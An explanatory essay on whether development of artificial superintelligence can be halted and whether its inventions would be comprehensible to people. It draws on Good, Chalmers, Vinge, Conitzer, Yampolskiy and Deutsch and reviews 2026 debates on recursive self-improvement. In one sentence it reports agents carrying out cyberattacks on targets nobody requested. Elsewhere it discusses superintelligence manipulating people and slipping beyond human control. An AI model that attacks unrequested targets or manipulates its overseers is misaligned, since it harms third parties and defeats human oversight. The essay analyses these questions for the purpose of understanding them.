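# Can the Development of Artificial Superintelligence Be Stopped, and Can Anyone Foresee What It Would Do?

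## What superintelligence is, and what stopping it would mean

Artificial superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of thinking. Nobody has built it, but several of the companies that make today's most capable AI intend to. Scientists, politicians and the heads of those companies disagree about whether anyone could stop them. A second dispute is over what such a system would do with its abilities, and whether people could foresee or even understand its inventions. The two disputes are connected because people would have to decide whether to stop superintelligence before they had seen it.

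The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what it runs on and whether it has experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets a much higher bar. Its superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, while taking at most a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which beats people at the board game Go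 but does nothing else, meets neither definition.

A system could meet Bostrom's definition but fall well short of DeepMind's, so a law banning superintelligence would take effect earlier if it used Bostrom's. Neither definition implies unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues argue that physics and the theory of computation would still limit a superintelligence, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or build anything it wanted out of nanobots.

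### Good's argument

The main reason to expect AI to far surpass human intelligence is an argument by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that outperforms even the cleverest person by far at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. Good argued that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

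Good attached a condition to that last sentence, which later writers often drop. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in an extract from one of Bostrom's books on the reading site Bookmate. Still, Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also didn't think he could predict what would come after it. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

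The philosopher David Chalmers later restated Good's argument as numbered premises, which makes it easier to see where one might object. The premises in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) are that there will be human-level AI; that if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and that if there is, there will soon be AI at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as people deciding that the outcome would be bad and preventing the research. Good's argument could therefore be sound and still leave open whether development can be stopped, because it concerns what happens if people keep building.

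The last premise is the most doubtful. A machine may be able to design a better machine without being able to keep making worthwhile improvements, each using no more resources than the last. Chalmers's example about speed shows how much depends on this. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that this is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues add that friction usually flattens such a curve into an S-shape long before it runs away, but nobody knows where the friction would set in for AI research. Good's reasoning is therefore compatible with an explosion that stops a little above the best human minds, and also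 with one that goes very far beyond them.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and they are set by training, not by engineers writing them by hand. The network works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts published in February 2026, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model on selected examples and reward it for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds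 of millions of dollars.

Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Newer models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, which takes more calculation during inference. Developers also connect models to web browsers and other tools so that the models can pursue a goal as "agents" with little supervision. Compute means the calculation used in training or inference, and also the chips that supply it.

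Whoever has a model's weights can copy the model and run it. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Developers can also copy much of a model's skill without its weights through distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's outputs. In one reported case, this cost about $10,000. Distillation requires the stronger model to exist already, so it spreads existing abilities but does not by itself advance the most capable models.

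Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls about threefold a year, though some estimates are nearer sixfold. They combine this with chips that deliver 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar each year and spending that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". How much ability a tenfold increase adds is much less certain. Algorithmic progress would also weaken a cap on chips. If the threefold rate continued for five years, a training run would need only 1/243 of today's compute to reach the same ability, and a fixed cap would allow far more than its drafters intended.

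Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research better. Whether this has begun depends on how much of the research the AI must do, and the companies disagree about that. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic applied the term only to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and concluded, "We are not there yet". By September, its chief executive was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, and he gave this as a main reason for slowing down. The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's model Claude was by then leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability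 to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a short instruction while people supervise.

It is harder to say how much this speeds things up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models gained as much on standard tests in one year as they would previously have gained in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the estimate and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, just before offering its shares to the public. This is a good reason to treat the estimate with caution. AI may also be slow to take over some parts of the work. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating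 to acquire a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

As of December 2026, AI does some things that only leading specialists could do before, and a few that no specialist had managed. Genewein and colleagues list, among other feats, an AI proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts, and a proposed AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers, written in a language that lets a computer check each step. In software, AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and has found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. In early 2025, Anthropic's models could complete tasks that take an engineer a little under an hour;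 by June 2026, the Hindustan Times reported, they could complete tasks that take more than a working day. Control of AI systems has not kept pace with their abilities. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. None of this amounts to superintelligence on either definition, because Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match even an average person across all tasks.

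### Four things people mean by "stopping AI"

Stopping superintelligence could mean, first, withdrawing all AI, including the models people already use. A complete withdrawal is impossible because nobody can recall the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It is not always clear who wants a withdrawal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a reaction to Amodei's essay that "we need to stop the technology entirely", which could mean a withdrawal or something milder.

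A halt, the milder measure, would stop the training of more capable general AI, temporarily or indefinitely, while existing models stay in use. OpenAI briefly paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. A leading company can therefore stop for a while, but whether its rivals would also stop, and for how long, is a harder question.

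A prohibition on superintelligence alone is narrower still. The best-known call for one is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025 and which has drawn more than 70,000 signatures. The signers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. They don't oppose AI tools, which they think may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The prohibition would formally let a great deal of training continue, but perhaps less could continue in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which training run would produce a superintelligence.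 An enforceable rule would probably need a safety margin that forbids runs some distance short of superintelligence, which would make it similar to a halt.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who proposes it, says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But pacing and halting are less distinct than this suggests. OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. If no developer could do so at some threshold, and all of them followed the rule, the result would be a halt.

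People who argue that development cannot be stopped deny that a halt or a prohibition would hold, and they can point to how far AI has already spread. That spread is close to decisive against withdrawal. Against a halt it counts for much less, because a halt leaves existing models where they are. Those who argue for prohibition defend the ban on superintelligence, in some cases with a halt in training as the means, and the organisers of the *Statement* want AI tools kept. The advocates of pacing reject the halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is really two claims. Evidence about chips and inspections can test the first. The second depends on how much one values AI's benefits, how much one fears that authoritarian states would build it first, and whether one shares his belief that it is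 possible to build AI safely. (If Anthropic ever ceased to believe that, he adds, it would stop.)

### Unforeseeable and incomprehensible

The dispute about what a superintelligence would invent also conflates the unforeseeable with the incomprehensible. Something is unforeseeable if nobody could state it in advance, though they might understand it afterwards. A listener can't predict the punchline of a good joke, for example, but gets it at once. Something is incomprehensible if a person can't understand it even after someone shows and explains it. In the same way, a dog can take worming tablets all its life, and no demonstration will teach it what they are for. Anyone who says a superintelligence's inventions would be to people what a moon rocket is to a house cat is claiming that they would be incomprehensible, which is a much stronger claim than that they would be surprising.

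People can understand a theory once it is found even if no one could have foreseen it. In *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, fasterplease retells a thought experiment from the DeepMind study in which an AI is trained on everything people knew about physics before Newton, then asked for general relativity. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the system could get there without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. No physicist of that time could have forecast the theory either, but students learn it today.

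If a superintelligence's work were unforeseeable but still comprehensible, people could examine each result once it appeared and refuse to take the next step. Examining the results would not help if people could not understand them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces that systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

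## The case that its inventions would be beyond human imagination

A house cat can watch a rocket launch and see much of what a person sees: a tall white object, fire, then a dot in the sky. It cannot conceive of a rocket, though, or of the Moon as a place where anyone might go. People who discuss superintelligence use the comparison to suggest that its inventions would be to humans what the rocket is to the cat. The analogy circulates without an author, usually in a sentence or two, and much of its force comes from the fact that nobody doubts the part about the cat. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

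1. A cat cannot conceive of a moon rocket, however often anyone shows it one.
2. The cat fails because its mind is too limited, and more information would not help.
3. A superintelligence's mind would exceed human minds about as far, and in the same way, as human minds exceed a cat's.
4. When one mind exceeds another by that much, it can make things that the lesser mind cannot conceive of even after seeing them.
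5. Therefore a superintelligence could make things that people could not conceive of even after seeing them.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. A cat that watched a thousand launches would be no closer to the idea of spaceflight. The fourth generalises from only people and animals, but it is fairly plausible if one accepts the third. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, which does not follow from the definition of superintelligence, because a mind can "greatly exceed" the best human minds without exceeding them by as much, or in the same way, as the premise requires. Chalmers's last premise would establish a gap of about the right size, like the one between a person and a mouse, but it is the most doubtful step in his argument.

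The writer Tim Urban has popularised an analogy similar to that of the cat and the rocket. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he asked his audience to imagine explaining to a chimp how people built a skyscraper. Toph's Notes' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* includes a passage in which Urban says a chimp can get used to skyscrapers but will never understand that humans built them, because in a chimp's world anything that huge is part of nature. Urban then pictures intelligence as a staircase and puts a machine two steps above people. In the extract reproduced in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he calls this machine "only slightly superintelligent" and concludes that people could never comprehend what it does, even if it tried to explain. But Urban assumes the size of this gap. Nobody has measured the steps, and nothing in the analogy shows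 that a slightly superintelligent machine would be two steps above people rather than a tenth of one.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so Bostrom and others are wrong to plot it on a single line from a small animal up to a genius, as if it were loudness in decibels. If he is right, "as far above people as people are above cats" has no clear meaning. But a weaker form of the third premise could still hold. It requires only that a machine could form some ideas that no person ever could, which might be possible even if the machine were worse than animals at some tasks.

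Whether the cat analogy applies to people depends on why cats cannot understand a rocket. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, from Notes from the Circus, objects that animal comparisons give listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities would produce it. If cats fail because they have no language in which anyone could explain a rocket to them, people are not in the same position. Vinding (2020) argues along these lines in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that people can already use game theory and evolutionary theory to describe any future intelligence in general terms, while chimps have no comparable way to describe people. But if cats fail because they cannot hold enough in mind at once, people have the same kind of limit, though a higher one, and the analogy would apply to whatever lies beyond it.

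### Inventions nobody would see coming

Some animal comparisons are about power and have little to do with imagination. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told *Omni* magazine that he could picture a time "when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* interprets the remark in terms of companionship and loyalty. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, begins with his pet rabbit biting him and observes that people mostly keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves so that they can restrain them. Both comparisons may be apt, but a person could be a superintelligence's pet and still understand what it had built.

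The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that animals can adapt and even invent things, but often only as fast as natural selection, which has to try each change out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our old models must be discarded". Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* explains that in physics, a singularity is a point where the equations that describe space and time stop making sense.

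Vinge's evidence was the experience of science fiction writers. Those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully ran into what he called "an opaque wall across the future", and it kept getting closer. Writers had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but by 1993, he thought, even an interplanetary empire lay beyond the wall. This is some evidence that a superintelligence's inventions would be unforeseeable, but not that they would be incomprehensible, because a novelist who cannot imagine the year 2100 might have no trouble following a history of it. Vinge also still made some predictions himself. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs along the way.

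One passage in the paper does bear on the stronger claim. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would produce a human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. If so, a mind can be far faster than another of its kind without having ideas the slower one couldn't follow.

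A system could count as superintelligent on speed and numbers alone. A million fast copies of a good engineer might well meet DeepMind's standard of outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts. But a good engineer with enough time could still work out what any of the copies had made. Only strong superhumanity would put people in the cat's place. Vinge believed that thinking about strong superhumanity would produce the best guesses about the future, but he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like.

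Team Ten's *AGI Analogies* (2018) describes two cats that agree to sit still whatever happens, until a person with a laser pointer makes them break the agreement at once. The cats don't recognise this as an attack. They might expect another cat to tempt them across the room, but no cat would think of developing a laser. The essay also gives the example of cows, which have got people to feed, house and protect them by being delicious, a method nobody would think of if they wanted a rich person's protection.

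The cows support only the weaker claim. Everyone understands the trick on hearing it, and the cows didn't think of it, so a strategy can be completely unexpected without coming from a superior mind. The laser pointer is harder to dismiss, because no explanation would help the cat. How far it applies to people is less clear. Like cats, people respond to some things without thinking, and an optical illusion still works on people who know the trick. But people have also worked out why many illusions fool them, while no cat has worked out the red dot. A superintelligence might therefore manipulate people in ways they could not resist but might still understand afterwards.

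### Ants with human servants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer develops an animal comparison in far more detail in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* His subject is alignment, which here means directing an AI to act in people's interests. He argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that no human could have dreamed of, and that human concepts would fit those options badly at best. He cannot give an example, since a human would then have dreamed of it. So he puts humans in the superintelligence's position. He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, as the ants understand service, and writes seven short memoirs from those humans' point of view.

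In the second memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They drop the anteaters beside the colonies and spear them at once, though sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The humans are doing what the ants rewarded them for, but the ants would be better off without them. Stories about AI that pursues the wrong goal often follow this pattern. In the best-known one, a machine built to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People who hear that story immediately see what went wrong, but the ants could not have anticipated the farms or understood an explanation of them afterwards, because they cannot form the concept of an anteater farm. Conitzer suggests that people may likewise never be able to understand what happened to them.

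In the fourth and fifth memoirs, a fungus infects the ants while the humans are under restrictions meant to make them safer. In the fourth, the humans may study the world but may help only by telling the ants things, much as some researchers propose building an AI that only answers questions. The humans manage to communicate where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants die. In the fifth, the humans may also act, but only in ways the ants could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, since ants understand redirecting an ant, but they may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. The rule might protect the ants from anteater farms, though Conitzer doubts even that, and it also denies them the cure. People could impose the same rule on a superintelligence and reject whatever they did not understand, but if the analogy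 holds, they would be giving up much of what they had built it for.

By the seventh memoir, the humans are trying to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The narrator is a junior engineer on a project to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop rapidly. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably like this, although its members disagreed and asking the ants is hopeless. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question even has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

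The memoirs make a strong case about what would follow if the gap between humans and AI were as wide as the one between ants and humans. They give no reason to expect such a gap, and Conitzer doesn't claim they do. He chose ants because other people use them to illustrate superintelligence and because they suit his purpose. He also considers the possibility that AI will surpass people, but not by much. It might, for example, understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime's study. People could then still take a useful part in decisions, with a lot of effort and help.

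Conitzer finds this hard to believe, for two reasons. Humans appeared only recently, so it would be odd if they already stood near the top of what is possible. And people could keep up through language and culture only if nothing significant were fundamentally beyond them, which he thinks nobody can be confident about. The first reason is a good one, but it concerns how intelligent a mind can be, and a machine might be enormously better than people at discovering things without its discoveries being hard to grasp. His evidence for the second is quantum physics, which people still do not understand intuitively a century after they developed it. But quantum physics is an odd counterpart to the cat's rocket, because physicists wrote the theory down, teach it to students and predict experiments with it, even though they lack a comfortable picture of what it means.

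Conitzer thinks AI is more likely to become vastly better than people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, while its understanding remains worse than theirs in others. Such a system might release an organism that kills everyone, and this danger need not be beyond human comprehension.

### Ideas that a kind of mind cannot form

Philosophers have a version of the strong claim that does not rank minds. In a 1989 paper on how the brain gives rise to consciousness, Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure. A property or theory is closed to a type of mind exactly when that mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp the property or understand the theory. Monkeys, for instance, cannot grasp the concept of an electron. McGinn thinks that people likewise cannot grasp whatever property of the brain accounts for consciousness, which would explain why they find the problem so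 difficult. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. A review of his book *What Kind of Creatures Are We?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses the distinction.

If a theory is closed to people, no amount of showing or explaining will help them understand it, so closure is incomprehensibility in the full sense. The idea also avoids Kelly's objection, because it requires only that minds differ in the concepts they can form, without assuming that they can be ranked on a single scale. A machine that formed concepts differently might make inventions closed to people without being much cleverer than they are overall. But people might not build such a machine, and Conitzer mentions the possibility that they will design something more like themselves, which might share many of their limits.

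It's also hard to find a clear case of cognitive closure in people. McGinn's own candidates are consciousness, the self and free will, and he needs to show that human minds cannot represent the true answers to these problems at all. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that a mind may be able to represent an answer, and even have good grounds for accepting it, while still finding it baffling. They call this psychological closure, and it does not imply cognitive closure. Quantum physics looks like an example of psychological closure. A cat's trouble with rockets is clearly cognitive closure, so the cat analogy requires people to have cognitive closure too, and long bafflement about a problem does not establish that they do.

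In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn argues that people may be unable even to ask certain questions, a limit he calls closure. He accepts that examples will be scarce, since nobody can present a question they are unable to formulate. People with this limit would not notice it, just as a child doesn't notice that something is wrong with asking why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. The lack of examples therefore doesn't count heavily against closure, but closure also gains no support from examples. If the evidence would look the same whether a claim is true or false, the claim should probably not change anyone's view much.

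Among scholars, David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, comes closest to the comparison of the cat and the rocket, but he uses a dog. The dog can fetch a ball but presumably cannot imagine that its food can is made of processed rock, or that machines also made of rock draw the white lines in the sky. In an essay excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert asks whether the dog could have any way of knowing that these ideas exist, and then asks the same about people. Someone who does not know what lies beyond the observable universe can still ask about it, but the dog cannot even form a question about the ideas it lacks. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot even conceive that questions exist.

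Wolpert (2022) argues that language and mathematics, the tools usually cited to show that people can think far beyond what evolution fitted them for, may themselves be limited. He calls language perhaps the most important cognitive prosthesis humanity has developed, but also "horribly limited". People formulate mathematics in human language too, so it may have the same limits, and nobody could tell from inside. He offers this as a "partial, sort-of, sideways answer", which seems about right. His reasons for not assuming that human thought can reach everything are good. They don't show that a superintelligence would reach what people cannot, or that it would make anything useful from it. He suggests that a sufficiently powerful computer might investigate what its creators cannot comprehend, but that is a hope about escaping the limits, not evidence of what they are.

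### Explanations too long for anyone to follow

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove what the analogies only suggest. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. He covers unpredictability in another paper. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. A full account would list all hundred facts and every weight in the network, but would not help anyone understand the decision. A short account would name the two most important facts, but would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the network might have decided differently without them.

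Yampolskiy borrows an argument from data compression to show that this problem can't always be avoided. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (four of two digits, two of one digit, and the empty string), so no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter version. The same holds for any length N, since there are 2ᴺ strings of that length and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. Because a string can encode a decision together with everything that produced it, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the complete record.

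Yampolskiy's arithmetic is right, but it shows only that some possible strings resist shortening, not that a useful invention would be among them. Things that work reliably tend to do so because of some regularity, and regularities make short descriptions possible. People also fail the standard of complete accuracy. Yampolskiy points out that they cannot explain how they recognise faces, and he accepts that the limit applies to every sufficiently complex intelligence. It would then apply to people, whose inventions are not usually beyond human imagination. Understanding how a design works also doesn't require knowing how a system arrived at it. Engineers could understand a new battery completely without knowing how an AI came up with it.

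Yampolskiy's argument from length is better. He says an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program might justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A person can follow that proof, but proofs can be of any length, and some would be too long for anyone to check. Human short-term memory holds about seven items. Yampolskiy argues that, compared with a machine that could hold a trillion, people would in practice be like the simplest computing devices in computer science, which cannot recognise patterns that more powerful devices handle easily.

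Other parts of the paper are weaker. Yampolskiy predicts that people will be unable to understand ideas that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high, but a test score doesn't measure which ideas a person can eventually learn. He also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof. But if a statement can't be proved from a given set of axioms, a machine using those axioms can't prove it either, so the machine would have no explanation that people lack.

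Yampolskiy's comparison with simple computing devices includes a concession that separates him from McGinn. He writes that people might belong to the same class as the machine "theoretically, given infinite time", and would fail only in practice. If a theory is closed to people in McGinn's sense, infinite time would not help them, just as it would not help the cat. If an explanation is merely too long, they could in principle read it in pieces, divide it among themselves, or have a computer check the steps. The results might still be incomprehensible in practice, since nobody has infinite time and a group may check every page without any member understanding the whole.

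## The case that people could understand it and foresee its limits

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that people can understand anything that any mind can understand. If he is right, a superintelligence might be enormously faster than people, but its ideas would never be beyond them in the way that people's ideas are beyond a cat. Other critics of the cat comparison argue that nobody can rank minds on one scale, that physics limits every mind, or that extra intelligence soon stops being very useful. These arguments aren't all consistent with one another, and some of the people who make them reject Deutsch's.

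### A mind that can explain anything

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that brains are universal computers, meaning that they can run any program given enough time and memory. An old laptop is universal in the same sense, so with enough memory it can do whatever a supercomputer does, only more slowly. If he is right, people's brain hardware limits them only in speed and memory, and they can add both by building better computers and thinking with them. Even if a machine had a special component for ideas that brains can't form, Deutsch argues, that component would only be computing something, so engineers could build a substitute and connect it to a brain.

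Deutsch applies the same reasoning to explanations. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes Deutsch's reply, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that people lack something no equipment could supply, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

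On this view, a cat lacks the right software. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, as if it had a theory of how doors open. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a program sophisticated enough to deal with situations no cat has met before, but that animals cannot explain what they do or tell a story about it. He guesses that someone who could rewire an ape's neurons in enough detail could give it a human intellect, though he thinks this would be highly immoral. People would therefore differ from cats in kind, with no further kind above them.

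The comparison with the supernatural is the weakest part of the argument. According to El Cronista's *Geoffrey Hinton, padre de la IA y premio Nobel*, Hinton said in October 2026 that machines may come to understand things people cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. Prime numbers aren't supernatural. They have an explanation that rats can't grasp, and Rees only needs to claim that the same is true of people and some other things. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that Rees has the more scientific view, because people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But people understand black holes fairly well, so what brains evolved to do is a poor guide to what they can do.

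It's also doubtful that running a program amounts to understanding it. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines using an endless notebook to compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows very fast, and having no idea what the result means. Another thinks that a brain with enough added hardware might come to understand anything. But the enhanced person couldn't explain it to their earlier self, just as an adult couldn't explain to a kindergartner what group theory implies for semiconductors. Deutsch could therefore be wrong about what people today could follow, even if he is right about what people might become.

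It is also unclear where universality begins. Patel pointed out that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which means they can't find the expiry date on a driver's license or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could. He thinks the cause must be software, including culture, because the numbers are so large, and he compared these people to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel objected that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests the cause is hardware. Deutsch replied that an unmeasured factor, such as how adults unconsciously treat children with certain traits, might produce the same correlation.

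This is possible, but it raises a problem for Deutsch. If some healthy people are universal and others aren't, there should be a threshold of ability above which a person can understand everything, and a sharp threshold at an IQ of 93, for example, is hard to believe. If universality comes in degrees, people may not have the highest degree. Deutsch can avoid both problems only by claiming that nearly everyone is already universal, and nobody has tested that by teaching quantum computing to people who can't add up a deposit slip.

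Yampolskiy concedes that people could probably work out everything in infinite time, but he denies that this matters in practice. In *Roman Yampolskiy*, an interview on the podcast Into the Impossible, he gives the example of a billion-page proof. Reading a page a minute without sleep, one person would need about 1,900 years to finish it. He adds that even a professor who thinks all people are universal explainers doesn't choose students at random, because only some will finish and publish on time.

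Deutsch's argument makes it less likely that people are in the cat's position, where no amount of time would help. But a government deciding whether to allow the next training run has months or perhaps a few years. If people would need a century to understand an invention, their understanding would come too late for that decision.

### Whether minds can be ranked

Kelly disputes the assumption that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. No scientific measure could do this. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could, but is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly expects AI to differ from human minds roughly as aeroplanes differ from birds. Engineers took the idea of flight from animals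 but used propellers and fixed wings, which no animal has. He also thinks that design involves trade-offs, so no single machine will do everything better than people.

Kelly's argument against ranking minds on a single scale gives little support to Deutsch's, because rejecting the scale doesn't make those minds any easier to understand. Kelly rejects the appeal to universal computation because it assumes unlimited time and memory, and very different computers will not be equivalent in real time. He therefore expects minds made of silicon to think unlike people. His list of possible minds includes one that uses quantum computing and "whose logic is not understandable to us".

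In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine could exceed people on every dimension of intelligence that matters, though he doesn't think his case depends on this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell calls "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because people allow it. This is a good answer to anyone who uses Kelly's argument to dismiss the danger. But it leaves open whether people could understand what the machine built, since one species can dominate another and still be comprehensible to it.

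Google DeepMind's researchers do use a single scale, at least as an ideal. Genewein and colleagues base their notion of intelligence on the Legg–Hutter score, which averages how well an agent does on every task a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. In its usual form, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all tasks μ, V is the reward the agent can expect to earn on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description therefore counts 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The scale has a top, because a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. But no computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Two agents may also have the same score and be good at quite different things.

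The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the idealised computer that runs it. Mathematicians often treat this choice as irrelevant in the limit, but Genewein and colleagues admit that it may matter in practice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to this kind of choice. They argue that combining many abilities into one number requires deciding how much each ability counts, and that an equally reasonable set of weights may give a very different number. A mathematical definition makes the weights precise, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones for comparing a machine with a person.

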